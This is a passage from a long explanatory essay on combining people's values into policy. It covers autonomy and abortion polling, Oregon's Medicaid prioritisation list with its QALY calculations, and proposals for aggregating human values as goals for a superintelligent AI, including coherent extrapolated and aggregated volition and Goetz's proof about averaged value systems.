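| Nobody may impose a heavy bodily burden on me for others' benefit | Ruled out | Ruled out | Allowed | Allowed |

All three readings protect Shimp, but they give different answers in other cases. A ban on abortion stops a doctor from touching a woman who wants the procedure, so the first reading allows the ban. The third reading rules it out because pregnancy and childbirth are a heavy burden. These answers assume that the fetus isn't a person with a body of its own. Someone who thinks it is could accept any of these readings and still support a ban.

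Vaccine mandates rarely involve force. In 1905 the US Supreme Court upheld a fine for refusing a smallpox vaccine, and modern mandates mostly bar unvaccinated people from certain jobs, schools or public places. Supporters can say that this leaves the choice with the individual, but few people would say the same of a state that barred women who had had abortions from universities and hospital jobs.

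Nearly every country forbids paying for a kidney, even when the seller wants the operation. Iran is the best-known exception. Someone who supports the ban may specify autonomy so that it doesn't cover the sale, because she thinks a person desperate for money isn't choosing freely. Or she may think autonomy does cover the sale but give more weight to protecting poor people from harm.

It is therefore hard to prove from people's verdicts alone that they are inconsistent. A man who supports both legal abortion and vaccine mandates may hold the third reading, or he may hold the second and give a lot of weight to stopping contagious diseases. But he contradicts himself if he defends abortion by saying that bodily autonomy is absolute and then supports a mandate. To test whether people apply the value consistently, researchers would have to ask the same respondents about several issues and about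 their reasons. Most polls deal with one issue at a time, but they give some idea of how consistent people are on that issue.

### A rough average from abortion polls

Pollsters have asked their most detailed questions about abortion. The General Social Survey, which has tracked American opinion since 1972, asks whether a pregnant woman should be able to get a legal abortion in various circumstances. The sociologist Alice Rossi wrote the six original items, which cover danger to the woman's health, rape, a serious defect in the baby, poverty, being unmarried and not wanting more children (Cowan, Hout and Perrett, 2021, *Updating A Time-Series of Survey Questions*). The survey later added "for any reason".

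The table combines results from that survey with two recent polls. YouGov asked whether people would support Congress legalising abortion in each case, and the respondents not shown in its rows were unsure. The General Social Survey figures are shares of all yes and no answers. They are approximate because they are calculated from unweighted counts in the survey's *abanyg*, *abrapeg* and *absingleg* tables.

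| Circumstance | Yes | No | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger to the woman's health | 78% | 9% | YouGov's *Abortion* (2026) |
| Rape or incest | 75% | 11% | YouGov, 2026 |
| First trimester | 58% | 22% | YouGov, 2026 |
| Rape | 83% | 17% | General Social Survey, 2021 |
| Unmarried and doesn't want to marry the man | 54% | 46% | General Social Survey, 2021 |
| Any reason | 60% | 40% | General Social Survey, 2021 |
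| Any reason | 67% | 33% | General Social Survey, 2024 |
| Any reason | 52% | 47% | AP-NORC's *Support for legal abortion remains strong* (2025) |

Each item has majority support. "Any reason" includes all the others, so voting item by item gives the simple rule that a woman may have an abortion whenever she wants one.

But that rule has no time limit, and many people want one. In 2024, 61% of adults in the AP-NORC poll said that abortion should be available for any reason. About half of these people also said that their state should not allow it after 24 weeks, and about a quarter said the same for 15 weeks, according to PBS's *Support for abortion access has risen since Supreme Court overturned Roe*. If everyone else would also forbid it at those points, about 70% of adults support a limit at 24 weeks and at most 54% support one at 15. The averaged rule then becomes roughly this:

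- Early in pregnancy, a woman may have an abortion for any reason.
- From some point between 15 and 24 weeks, the state may forbid it.
- There are exceptions for danger to her health and for rape, though the questions about these don't mention how far along she is. We can't tell whether a majority would allow them late in pregnancy.

The first clause rests on uncertain polling. AP-NORC's 52% has a margin of error of 3.6 points, so the true share could easily be below half. The figure was nine points higher the year before. A ministry that used a slightly different poll might adopt a much stricter rule.

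### What the polls leave out

These poll questions are about what the law should allow, not what bodily autonomy requires or how much weight it should get, and people may answer with many values in mind. A strict reading of autonomy can't explain the 29-point gap between the items on rape and on unmarried women, because a woman's body is equally her own in both cases. Some respondents may think that a woman who consents to sex gives up part of her claim to autonomy. Others may feel more sympathy for a rape victim.

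Cowan and colleagues also point out that the Rossi items can't separate a person's moral position from her view of the law and don't cover how hard it is to get an abortion. They developed new questions for the 2018 survey, including whether people are morally opposed to abortion, regardless of whether they think it should be legal, and whether they would help a friend or relative who had decided to have one. The judge in McFall's case would have needed separate questions like these to express his view.

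Two statements in a more recent survey come closer to measuring abstract values. ZENIT's *Although support remains higher, a poll shows a slight decline in support* (2026) reports that 52% of American adults say their views fit the statement that the decision belongs solely to the pregnant woman, and 39% say the same of the statement that life begins at conception and that an embryo has rights. About a third say both describe their views at least to some degree. Accepting two conflicting values is normal and doesn't necessarily mean these people are confused. But we would need their specifications and weights to know what they want the law to do.

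Other answers are harder to reconcile. Cowan and colleagues report that, of the people who rejected at least one of Rossi's circumstances, 20% still agreed that abortion should be legal for any reason. In the table's 2021 figures, more people also said yes to "any reason" than to the unmarried woman. Perhaps "any reason" makes people think about who should decide, while a particular reason makes them think about whether it is a good one. Good Authority's *Half of Americans support abortion on demand* suggests that people's answers about the unmarried woman now mostly reflect their general attitude to abortion.

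Smith (1983), in *Children and Abortions*, a report on an experiment with question order, warned that most people put their attitudes together from experience, conversations and scraps of news rather than holding them ready-made. If that is true of abortion, which people have argued about for decades, it is probably even more true of what makes an advance directive valid. A survey of specifications would therefore partly collect answers that people made up on the spot.

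### Do people agree on anything more than a phrase?

Gallie's idea of an essentially contested concept raises a doubt about averaging specifications of bodily autonomy. A campaigner for abortion rights and a campaigner against vaccines may share only a slogan, in which case an average of their specifications would be meaningless.

History gives this doubt some support. In 1803 the physician Thomas Percival wrote that patients have a right to the truth, but that the right is "suspended, and even annihilated" if the truth might kill them. Modern doctors also believe in patients' rights and in preventing harm, but many would consider Percival's rule a violation of autonomy. Beauchamp says medical ethics has moved from a model centred on the patient's welfare to one centred on autonomy. If people can accept the same values and support nearly opposite rules, their agreement on the values may mean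 little.

Still, it matters if they recognise the same clear cases. All three readings in the earlier table protect Shimp, and people who hold different readings could argue about vaccines by asking how closely vaccination resembles a forced operation. If they meant different things by the word, they would have no reason to care about each other's comparisons. Gallie thought that rival users of a contested concept all recognise some original example of it. Whether shared cases can also make one specification morally correct is a separate question.

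Researchers running a survey could check for this kind of agreement before averaging the answers. They could first ask about a forced bone marrow donation and exclude from the average anyone who thinks it raises no issue of autonomy. They could also ask separately about the moral status of the fetus, since people who disagree about that may still agree about autonomy.

### Rules that nobody holds

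Averaging can produce a rule that no respondent proposed. Suppose three people specify when a refusal of treatment should bind doctors. Fay says it must be written and witnessed, Gus says it must be witnessed and less than a year old, and Hana says it must be written and less than a year old. Each condition has two supporters, so a majority vote on each one produces a rule that requires all three, which is stricter than anyone proposed.

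In this example, the combined rule is easy to defend. If a patient's refusal is written and recent but has no witness, Fay and Gus would both reject it for the same reason. Whichever condition is missing, two of the three people would likewise share a reason for rejecting the refusal. The combined rule therefore always gives a verdict that two of them would give and can explain to the patient.

Averages of numbers can be much harder to justify. Cowan and colleagues report that, over the long run, Americans accept an average of 3.9 of Rossi's six reasons for an abortion. But roughly 40% accept all six, so the rest accept only about 2.5 on average. A law allowing four reasons might permit an abortion because a woman is poor but not because she is single. Someone who thinks the decision is the woman's own couldn't justify that law, and neither could someone who would allow abortion only in emergencies.

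The division also follows party lines. In AP-NORC's 2025 poll, three-quarters of Democrats supported abortion for any reason and seven in ten Republicans opposed it. Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans Continue to Say Abortion Should Be Legal* (2026) finds that the gap between the parties on legal abortion has grown from 24 points in 2007 to 48.

A defender of averaging can say that laws are often compromises that no legislator would have written alone, and that a fair procedure justifies them. This is a good answer for a ministry that has to pass some law, but it implies that the average is a compromise rather than a finding about what bodily autonomy requires.

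Averaging also makes the complaint that the reasoning behind specified rules is hidden more serious. When Beauchamp proposes a rule about parents, we can ask him for his argument, but there may never have been an argument for a mean of thousands of answers. Ministers could treat the average as a first draft and revise it until it fits the rest of the law, as Beauchamp's test of coherence suggests. That would help, but it would give the people who revise the rule more influence over it than everybody else.

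### Can anyone write the rules down?

Furlan defends the *uncodifiability thesis*, which holds that no finite set of rules can fully state how moral properties depend on ordinary facts. One reason is holism, the view that the same fact can count for a conclusion in one situation and against it in another. If a patient calmly repeats "no blood," that normally makes her refusal more credible, but it may be a reason to doubt the refusal if her mother is coaching her from the bedside. We could add a clause about coaching, but other facts could change the significance of coaching, and Furlan thinks there may be infinitely many such combinations.

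Even if someone could write all the clauses, he argues, the result would resemble the US tax code, which he says runs to 70,000 pages. New rules would conflict and need more rules to reconcile them. He would rather cultivate good judgement about particular cases.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reply that there must be a pattern that rules could capture. People learn to use words like "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, which would be impossible if right acts had nothing in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* sets out a similar argument, that unless moral judgement is magic, it must rest on at least an implicit grasp of regularities. Furlan answers that a pattern needn't be an exact rule. For example, nearly all crows are black, but the next one might not be.

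Onora O'Neill and Roger Crisp argue that all principles are somewhat indeterminate and take judgement to apply, so someone who believes in principles can accept that principles will never be complete. That seems right for medicine, where a rule that gives the correct answer in most cases is worth having as long as doctors can depart from it in unusual ones.

Averaging specifications doesn't strictly need a complete code either. A ministry could describe one patient in detail and ask people what autonomy requires for her. Their scores could then reflect any fact about the case, including the mother at the bedside. The weights are a bigger difficulty. The calculations so far gave each person a single weight for autonomy, but Furlan says we can't know in advance how much a consideration will matter in a new case. If he is right, the ministry has to ask for both new scores and new weights for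 each case.

His argument also raises the question of whom to ask. If specifying autonomy takes practised judgement, a nurse who has seen hundreds of refusals may be better at it than someone who has never thought about one, but a plain average gives their answers equal weight. The nurse may also have picked up her profession's habits, as Percival did. The doctor on duty can't poll either of them at night about an unconscious patient, so he or she needs an existing rule and some freedom to interpret it.

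## Oregon's Medicaid list: both methods applied to health care

Between 1989 and 1993, Oregon tried to use its residents' values to decide which treatments Medicaid would cover. The state first ranked treatments with a formula that used the public's average ratings of ill health. When that ranking proved unacceptable, officials started again from general values that residents had named at public meetings.

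In 1989, Oregon passed a law to extend Medicaid, the insurance for poor people that states and the federal government fund together, to everyone below the federal poverty line. The state would pay for this by covering fewer treatments. About 400,000 Oregonians had no health insurance in 1991. The law created a Health Services Commission of five doctors, a public health nurse, a social worker and four consumers of health care to rank health services from most to least important. The legislature would then decide how far down the list the state could afford to go, but couldn't change the order.

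### The cost-utility formula

The commission ranked pairs of a condition and a treatment, such as appendicitis and removal of the appendix. For its draft list it calculated a ratio for each pair:

cost of treatment / (years of benefit × gain in quality of life)

The bottom of this fraction is the number of *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs) the treatment adds. A year in full health counts as 1 QALY, and a year in a state halfway between death and full health counts as 0.5. Treatments with a lower cost per QALY ranked higher.

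Doctors estimated an average patient's chances, five years later, of death, of a return to former health and of up to three lasting kinds of ill health, both with and without the treatment. To put numbers on ill health, the commission adapted the Quality of Well-Being scale, which Robert Kaplan and colleagues had developed in California. The scale starts at 1 for perfect health and subtracts an amount for each symptom or limitation.

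The amounts to subtract came from a telephone survey in early 1990. Interviewers asked 1,001 residents to rate states of health from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (good health). The Oregon Health Services Commission's *Prioritization of Health Services* (1991) gives the example of someone who rates the best state at 95 and pain in the back or joints at 70, a deduction of 0.25. The average deduction for this pain was 0.253. Needing help to eat or go to the bathroom took off another 0.106, so a year with both problems was worth 1 − 0.253 − 0.106 = 0.641.

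In *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* (1992), the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, calculated the benefit of treating painful periods. The table combines the chances the office used with the average ratings given by everyone in the survey.

| State of health | Quality of life | Chance without treatment | Chance with treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
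| Pain and discharge | 0.675 | 90% | 20% |
| Sexual difficulties | 0.724 | 10% | 5% |
| Perfect health | 1 | 0% | 75% |
| Expected quality of life | | 0.680 | 0.921 |

The gain is 0.241. If the treatment cost $1,000 and worked for 20 years (both figures are invented), it would add 4.8 QALYs at about $207 each.

Women rated these symptoms as less bad than men did. The gain from treatment is 0.228 with women's ratings and 0.261 with men's. Using only women's ratings would have moved the treatment ten places down the final list.

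### What the survey measured

The formula averages preferences, but only between states of health. The residents didn't say which treatments the state should fund. Doctors supplied the probabilities, so Oregon separated tastes from beliefs, much as Gilboa and colleagues did with the duellists.

The survey also didn't ask people to make trade-offs. Other methods ask how many years of life a person would give up for better health, or what risk of death she would accept for it. A QALY calculation treats ten years with a condition rated at 50 as equal to five healthy years, but someone who gave that rating might refuse to trade the ten years for the five.

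Everyone used the same scale, from death to good health, which resembles the equal ranges described earlier. But some people used only part of the scale. The commission divided every deduction by 100, even if a person's ratings ran only from 50 to 80, so people with narrow ranges had less influence on the averages.

The order of the questions mattered too. Interviewers described a person with several problems, then removed the problems one at a time. The last one left was having to be in bed or in a wheelchair that someone else controlled. Respondents compared it directly with perfect health, and the average deduction was 0.560, compared with 0.077 in Kaplan's survey. Interviewers removed loss of consciousness from seizures, blackouts or coma first, so the commission counted only how much it worsened an already very bad state. The deduction was 0.114, slightly less than the 0.123 for being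 on prescribed medicine or a diet.

According to the Office of Technology Assessment, 38% of respondents gave at least one logically inconsistent answer, such as rating a health state higher when it included an extra problem. Half of those at or below the poverty level did. The commission kept these answers so that the sample would represent Oregon. The average ratings of consistent and inconsistent respondents were closely correlated, but the Office concluded that the ratings were not yet fit for setting priorities.

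### Why the draft failed

The draft appeared in 1990, and the commission soon withdrew it. DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the programme, recall in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* (2007) that the draft ranked cheap, effective treatments for minor problems, such as crooked teeth from thumb-sucking, above moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions.

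The physician David Hadorn reported the best-known examples in *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon* (1991). The draft list ranked capping a tooth just above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, in which an embryo grows outside the womb, which can kill the woman. It ranked splints for a painful jaw joint just above removing an inflamed appendix.

| Treatment | Gain in quality of life | Years | Cost | Cost per QALY |
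|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping a tooth | 0.08 | 4 | $38.10 | $119 |
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | 0.71 | 48 | $4,015 | $118 |
| Splints for a jaw joint | 0.16 | 5 | $98.51 | $123 |
| Removing the appendix | 0.97 | 48 | $5,744 | $123 |

(The gains are rounded, which is why the first two ratios come out in the opposite order to the draft.)

The state could buy splints for 58 people for the price of one appendix operation. Each splint adds 0.8 QALYs, so together they add 46.4, about as much as the 46.6 from saving the appendicitis patient's life. Under the commission's formula, many small benefits can outweigh one person's life, just as many neighbours' mild preferences outweighed the sleeper's strong one. The commission knew that its formula gave the same score to helping ten people a little and helping one person ten times as much. It had considered a correction but left it out.

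The appendix operation scored nearly sixty times as high as a splint on benefit, and ranked below it only when the commission divided benefit by cost. DiPrete and Coffman are therefore only partly right to conclude that such a formula can measure the cost of remedying a condition but not the importance of treating it.

Marion Hans and Jane Hall, two Australian health researchers, partially defend Oregon's list in *The Oregon Plan*. They explain that a high rank means a treatment produces more health per dollar than treatments further down, not that it saves more lives. But they doubt that one list can rank whole treatments, since the same heart operation helps some patients much more than others. They think a better question would be whether to fund slightly more heart surgery and slightly fewer hip replacements.

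### Thirteen values

For its next attempt, the commission turned to what residents had said at 47 community meetings. A citizens' group, Oregon Health Decisions, ran the meetings using a set format. People discussed issues such as long life versus quality of life, prevention versus treatment, and care for the old versus care for the young. The organisers had hoped to survey people's preferences as well, but the two-hour meetings were too short.

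Thirteen values emerged:

- prevention
- quality of life
- cost-effectiveness
- ability to function
- equity
- effectiveness of treatment
- benefit to many
- mental health and chemical dependency
- personal choice
- community compassion
- impact on society
- length of life
- personal responsibility

Most of these are abstract values in the sense used earlier. The commission acknowledged that treating mental illness and addiction is a service, but took it to reflect a value because people had insisted on it so strongly.

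More than 1,000 people came, but they weren't typical of Oregon. Hans and Hall report that 56% worked in health care and that less than 10% had incomes below the poverty level, though the plan was for the poor. The telephone survey was probably more representative of the state.

People at the meetings didn't rank the values, put numbers on them, or settle what each one required. One person who named personal responsibility might have wanted smokers to wait longer for treatment, while another might have wanted the state to help them quit.

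### From values to a list

The commissioners themselves sorted the values under three headings: value to society, value to an individual who needs the service, and whether the service is essential to basic health care. Prevention and quality of life appeared under all three, while equity and personal choice appeared only under value to an individual. As with the blood-donation questionnaire, the grouping could affect how much each value counted.

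The commissioners also divided health care into 17 categories. Each commissioner gave each heading a weight from 0 to 100 and scored every category from 1 to 10 under each heading. The Oregon Health Services Commission imagines a commissioner who scores infertility treatment 10 for value to an individual, 2 for value to society and 1 for being essential. If her weights were 40, 80 and 80 (invented figures), the total would be

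(40 × 10) + (80 × 2) + (80 × 1) = 640,

out of a possible 2,000. The commissioners then compared scores, argued about large differences and could change their minds before staff averaged the totals. They ranked the categories as follows:

| Commission's label | Categories, from highest to lowest |
|---|---|
| Essential | 1. Acute illness, treatment prevents death with full recovery; 2. Maternity care; 3. Acute illness, treatment prevents death without full recovery; 4. Preventive care for children; 5. Chronic fatal illness, treatment lengthens and improves life; 6. Reproductive services such as contraception; 7. Comfort care for the dying; 8. Preventive dental care; 9. Proven preventive care for adults |
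| Very important | 10. Acute non-fatal illness, full recovery; 11. Chronic non-fatal illness, one treatment improves life; 12. Acute non-fatal illness, incomplete recovery; 13. Chronic non-fatal illness, repeated treatment improves life |
| Valuable to certain individuals | 14. Faster recovery from illness that would pass anyway; 15. Infertility treatment; 16. Less effective preventive care for adults; 17. Treatment that does little or no good |

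Oregon's second attempt only partly averaged specifications, because the public named the values but eleven commissioners specified and weighted them. The arithmetic may also have been closer to averaging preferences. The printed formula multiplies a weight by a score for each commissioner and then averages the products. If staff used each commissioner's own weights, they averaged eleven overall judgements. To average specifications, they would have had to average the weights and the scores separately before multiplying.

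The commission also still used the telephone survey, to rank treatments within most categories by net benefit, the expected gain in quality of life without dividing by cost. The commissioners then moved treatments by hand when a position seemed unreasonable. For example, they considered how common and how costly a condition was, and made sure that preventing a disease didn't rank below treating its severe form.

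The resulting list had 709 entries, and the state proposed to cover the first 587. It is unclear how much the survey affected the order. The Oregon Health Services Commission calls net benefit second in importance only to the categories, while the Office of Technology Assessment says it ultimately wasn't an important factor. The Office corrected the survey for inconsistent answers and found that 49 treatments would have moved by ten lines or more, but none would have crossed the coverage cutoff.

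Hans and Hall object that the list largely ignored cost. Taken literally, it also required the state to fund every service in a higher category before any in a lower one, so everyone eligible for heart surgery would have an operation before anyone got a new hip. The formula had let many small benefits outweigh a life, whereas under the ranked categories no number of them could.

### The federal objection

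Oregon needed federal permission to change Medicaid. In August 1992 the health secretary, Louis Sullivan, refused it, saying the plan conflicted with the Americans with Disabilities Act, a 1990 law against discrimination. His department argued that the survey reflected the prejudices of people without disabilities, and that a ranking based on it gave less value to disabled people's lives than to others'.

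Under the formula, a treatment that gave someone ten more years of life would add 10 QALYs if that person was otherwise healthy, but only 6.27 if they used a wheelchair, because the average deduction for using a walker or a wheelchair under one's own control was 0.373. That deduction was doubtful because this was another problem that the interviewers had left until last; Kaplan's deduction for it was 0.060.

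The 1989 law let people who received Medicaid because they were old, blind or disabled keep their existing benefits, but other people on Medicaid could also have disabilities or acquire them. The commissioners' own categories raised a similar problem because they ranked saving a life with full recovery above saving a life without it. That ranking would have disadvantaged some disabled people even without the survey.

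According to DiPrete and Coffman, federal lawyers would accept only two objective factors: whether a treatment prevents death and what it costs. The commissioners didn't think their method was biased, but they removed the survey results and revised the list. The Clinton administration approved the plan in March 1993, with conditions. With most measures of outcome gone, the commissioners' judgement counted for more. Removing the survey results protected disabled people from the survey's biases, but not from any the commissioners might have.

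The commission replaced the 17 categories with nine in 2006 and gave each a published weight, from 100 for maternity and newborn care to 1 for care that makes no real difference. It multiplied each category's weight by scores for a condition's effects and for how well treatment works.

In 2024 Oregon enacted Senate Bill 1508, which stops the commission's successor from relying on QALYs or similar measures in coverage decisions. A federal rule issued the same year restricts measures that discount the value of extending disabled people's lives. Oregon agreed in 2022 to phase out the list by January 2027.

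### Whose ratings should count?

An obvious answer to the federal objection is to ask people who have the condition to rate it. In Oregon's survey, people with experience of a condition thought it significantly less bad in 12 ratings and significantly worse in none. The average deduction for using a walker or wheelchair was 0.385 among people who had never used one and 0.238 among those who had.

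This is weak evidence that people adapt to disability. Only 78 respondents had used a walker or wheelchair, and some may have needed it for just a few weeks. These respondents may also have learned what life with a wheelchair is like, rather than changed what they want.

Using patients' ratings would help disabled people in one way and harm them in another. Suppose one treatment extends a wheelchair user's life by ten years, and another lets a wheelchair user walk for ten years.

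| Whose ratings | QALYs from saving the life | QALYs from restoring walking |
|---|---|---|
| People without experience | 6.15 | 3.85 |
| People with experience | 7.62 | 2.38 |

The two figures in each row add up to 10, so a higher value for a disabled person's life means a lower value for treating the disability. The Office of Technology Assessment found that using patients' ratings would usually have moved treatments down Oregon's list. Six treatments would have crossed the coverage cutoff at line 587, with three gaining coverage and three losing it.

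The state could avoid this by counting every year of life saved as 1, whoever lives it, and using ratings only for treatments that improve health. But then a treatment that saved a patient's life and cured him would count the same as one that saved his life but left him ill.

The usual argument for using the public's ratings is that everyone pays for the service and anyone may need it. A healthy taxpayer rating blindness is a little like Harsanyi's chooser, who might turn out to be anybody. But Harsanyi counted only informed preferences, and most taxpayers know little about being blind and may imagine the terrible first week rather than life years later.

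Patients know more about the tenth year, but they may have lowered their hopes. The philosopher Jon Elster called preferences *adaptive* when people adjust them to what they can get, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Sen similarly argues that people who have been poor for a long time may learn to want little, so a government that measured only their satisfaction could underestimate what they need.

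The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes thinks people are too quick to apply this idea to disabled people. We usually dismiss someone's contentment as adaptive only when we already believe her situation is bad. If the only evidence that it is bad comes from people who have never been in it, the argument is circular.

Adaptation also takes different forms. One wheelchair user may have found new work and new friends, so her life is better than it was just after her accident. Another may have given up on everything he used to enjoy. A third may feel the same as before but now save low ratings for days of severe pain. All three might raise their rating from 60 to 75, and researchers who recorded only the ratings couldn't tell these cases apart.

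### Changing the preference instead of the world

If a person's good consists in having her preferences satisfied, we can benefit her either by giving her what she wants or by getting her to want what she has. The philosopher Zinke raises this as a problem for the view that we should satisfy preferences.

Suppose an operation that restores walking costs $10,000 and adds 0.385 QALYs a year for 20 years. It adds 7.7 QALYs in total, at about $1,300 each. A $500 course of counselling leaves the patient in her wheelchair but reduces the deduction from 0.385 to 0.238. Over 20 years, this adds 2.94 QALYs at about $170 each, so Oregon's original formula would rank counselling far above the operation.

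Counselling can help someone live well after an injury, but the formula would give the same credit to a pill that simply stopped her from minding the injury. A preference utilitarian can answer that the patient has preferences about her own preferences. If she would rather walk than be made content with not walking, the pill frustrates something she wants now. But once she has taken it, she may be glad she did, and the utilitarian has to explain why her earlier preference should count for more than her later one.

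Derek Parfit makes a related point by imagining a drug that is addictive but harmless and gives no pleasure. Someone offers to give you a strong desire for the drug every morning, along with a lifetime's supply. You would have thousands of strong desires, all satisfied, but few people think this would make your life better.

Averaging specifications is also vulnerable to this. A government could run a campaign to persuade people that autonomy requires very little, then survey them and announce that its policies respect autonomy. If specifications can be true or false, we can at least ask whether the campaign gave people good reasons or misled them.

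### Doing without preferences

Daniel Hausman, whose argument for a common scale of utility came up earlier, thinks health services shouldn't measure health by surveying preferences. In his view, preferences are at best evidence of what is good for people, and they are good evidence only when people are well informed, judge competently and are thinking about their own good. In *Valuing Health* (2015) he argues that people rating unfamiliar conditions in a survey don't meet this standard. Many have no settled preference, so they make one up during the interview.

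An official who averages these answers is leaving a difficult question to people who have thought about it for a few seconds. Hausman would rather examine the reasons for thinking one condition worse than another. He also distinguishes how much a condition matters to the person who has it from how much it should matter to a liberal state. He thinks the state should be concerned mainly with how far ill health causes suffering and limits what people can do. Adaptation is then less of a problem, because a wheelchair user's inability to climb stairs still counts even if they no longer mind it.

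Somebody still has to decide how much pain is as bad as a given loss of movement. Hausman would give that task to deliberating groups. That would be better than a telephone survey, but Oregon's meetings show how easily such groups can be unrepresentative. A patient could also complain that the state is measuring her health by a standard she doesn't share.

Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius take that complaint seriously. In *Well-Being Policy: What Standard of Well-Being?* (2015), they argue that when governments try to improve people's lives, they should go by each person's own *welfare values*, meaning what she cares about as part of her life going well. They call this *pragmatic subjectivism* and base it on respect for the people a policy affects. Someone could accept it as a rule for governments and still believe that some things are good for people whatever they think.

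Welfare values differ from preferences. A pianist who can no longer walk may rate her condition at 40 after a bad day and 80 after a good concert, though she values music and independence equally on both days. A hillwalker with the same injury may have lost most of what he valued. Oregon's survey would have given both the same deduction, 0.373. Under Haybron and Tiberius's proposal, the pianist might gain more from an accessible concert hall than from a risky operation, while the hillwalker might gain more from the operation.

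Like averaging specifications, this proposal involves starting from values and working out what they require in particular circumstances. But each person's answer determines only what counts as a benefit to her, so nobody has to live by an average. The proposal also deals better with the pill. If the pianist stops minding her loss of independence but still values being independent, the pill hasn't given her what she values. A pill that also changed her values would bring back the old problem.

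The proposal doesn't settle how Oregon should divide its budget. If the state can't pay for both the concert hall and the operation, it still has to decide how much weight to give the pianist's benefit relative to the hillwalker's.

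## Averaging whole value systems: proposals, a proof against and an algorithm

Oregon combined its residents' values to settle one budget. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed a much larger project, setting the goal of a machine far more intelligent than people. Under his proposal, *coherent extrapolated volition*, the machine should work out what we would want if we knew more, had considered more arguments, and understood and controlled ourselves better. It should then act on those wishes where they agree. In an example from Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a friend asks you to fetch orange juice from the fridge, but there is only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you think she would ask for it if she could see into the fridge. Extrapolated volition is a version of idealised preferences, and Arbital lists Harsanyi's theory among the theories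 closest to it.

### Goertzel's average and his blend

Yudkowsky's harder example is Fred, who has decided to murder Steve. Fred says Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. His real motive is hatred, and if it faded he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010), in *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, changes the story so that Fred wants to marry Susie. Fred says he wants to because she is smart and sexy, but the real reason is that she reminds him of his mother, and a wiser Fred would call off the wedding. Goertzel thinks most people would be very wary of a machine that overruled them on such grounds.

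He therefore starts from what people choose now. He describes each person by their goals and beliefs together, because what a goal amounts to often depends on beliefs. Two people may both want to obey God and disagree about what God commands. Goertzel's method, *coherent aggregated volition*, looks for a single set of goals and beliefs that does well on four criteria:

- it is logically consistent;
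- it is compact, so that a short description captures it;
- it is similar, on average, to the sets that people actually hold;
- there is good evidence for its beliefs.

These criteria conflict. A set of values that resembles everybody's will probably contain contradictions, and removing them will make it less like at least one person's. Goertzel leaves open how to weigh the criteria against each other, how to measure evidence and what kind of average to use. He expects people to argue about these choices and considers the freedom an advantage. But two governments could then derive different goals from the same population, and each would have to defend its choices on some other ground.

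The method also keeps more of people's faults than Yudkowsky's does, because Fred's wish to kill Steve goes into the average. Goertzel suggests using only the goals people show in a reflective frame of mind. That would exclude a wish to kill that someone has only in a rage, but not one they still have when calm.

By 2012 Goertzel thought people were misreading "aggregated" as "averaged", so he proposed *coherent blended volition* to make his meaning clearer. He took the idea of a conceptual blend from Fauconnier and Turner's work on creativity. A blend combines the most important parts of several ideas into a new one that makes sense by itself. Everyone who contributes views must agree that the blend includes enough of their own. People would do the blending together, with help from the internet, instead of leaving it to software.

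Ana, Ben and Carla could try this with compulsory blood donation. A blend might be a law that requires every healthy adult to answer a yearly request for blood but lets them say no. Ana would keep control of her body, and Ben and Carla would probably get more donors. Averaging scores would not have produced this idea. But each person has a veto, so although three people might agree on a blend, millions almost certainly wouldn't, and their government would need some other way to decide.

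### Goetz's proof

Phil Goetz argued in 2010 that averaging value systems destroys the useful fit among each person's values. People's values tend to come in sets; for example, he seldom met vegetarians who opposed welfare, or oilmen who supported animal rights. He suggested that evolution and reflection have adjusted each person's values to conflict less with one another, and that averaging undoes this adjustment.

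His model has three parts:

1. Each value is a node in a network. A person holds value i with a strength vᵢ between 0 and 1.
2. Each pair of values has a connection wᵢⱼ between −1 and 1, which measures how far the two values recommend the same behaviour. The environment fixes the connections, so they are the same for everyone.
3. A person's internal conflict is −(the sum of wᵢⱼ × vᵢ × vⱼ over all pairs). Goetz treats this as an energy that people try to minimise. Strongly held values that agree lower it, and strongly held values that clash raise it.

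Now take one pair of values and ask how much conflict it adds, on average, in three kinds of value system.

- *Real people.* The average contribution is −wᵢⱼ × mean of (vᵢ × vⱼ).
- *The averaged system.* It holds every value at its mean strength, so the contribution is −wᵢⱼ × (mean vᵢ) × (mean vⱼ).
- *A patchwork.* For each value separately, we pick a person at random and copy the strength with which they hold it. Because the picks are independent, the expected product of two strengths is the product of their means. The expected contribution is again −wᵢⱼ × (mean vᵢ) × (mean vⱼ).

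The averaged system therefore has exactly as much conflict as we would expect from a patchwork. If real people's values fit together better than a patchwork's, the averaged system has more conflict than real people do on average.

Goetz gives an example with three values. A and B agree completely (a connection of 1), and so do B and C, but A and C clash (−1).

| | Strength of A | Strength of B | Strength of C | Conflict |
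|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Second person | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.75 |

The average's conflict is −(0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25) = −0.75. In the patchwork, B is always 1, while A and C are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Three of the four possible patchworks have a conflict of −1, and the fourth, which has neither A nor C, has a conflict of 0, so the mean is also −0.75.

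The loss is a covariance, as in the blood-donation example, but here it is between the strengths of two values. Each pair of values adds wᵢⱼ times its covariance to the conflict. In the example, the person who holds A doesn't hold C, so the covariance of A and C is −0.25. Multiplying that by their connection of −1 gives +0.25, which is the whole difference between −1 and −0.75.

Goetz also argued that averages are unstable. Someone who adopted the average above could reduce the conflict to −1 by raising either A or C to full strength, so a society that adopted it could drift towards either person's values. Goertzel had seen something similar when he used a reasoning program to repair inconsistent beliefs one at a time. The result was sometimes very different from the original beliefs, even when there was a consistent set similar to them.

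The proof doesn't apply if people's values are truly independent of one another. Goetz accepted that a thorough statistical analysis might find independent values beneath the ones people name, but he doubted that it would remove the whole difference. He also considered an objection from machine learning, where averaging several programs' predictions tends to give better results than using any one program. He replied that those programs all have the same goal, like a crowd with identical values voting on what to do.

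### Is conflict a fault?

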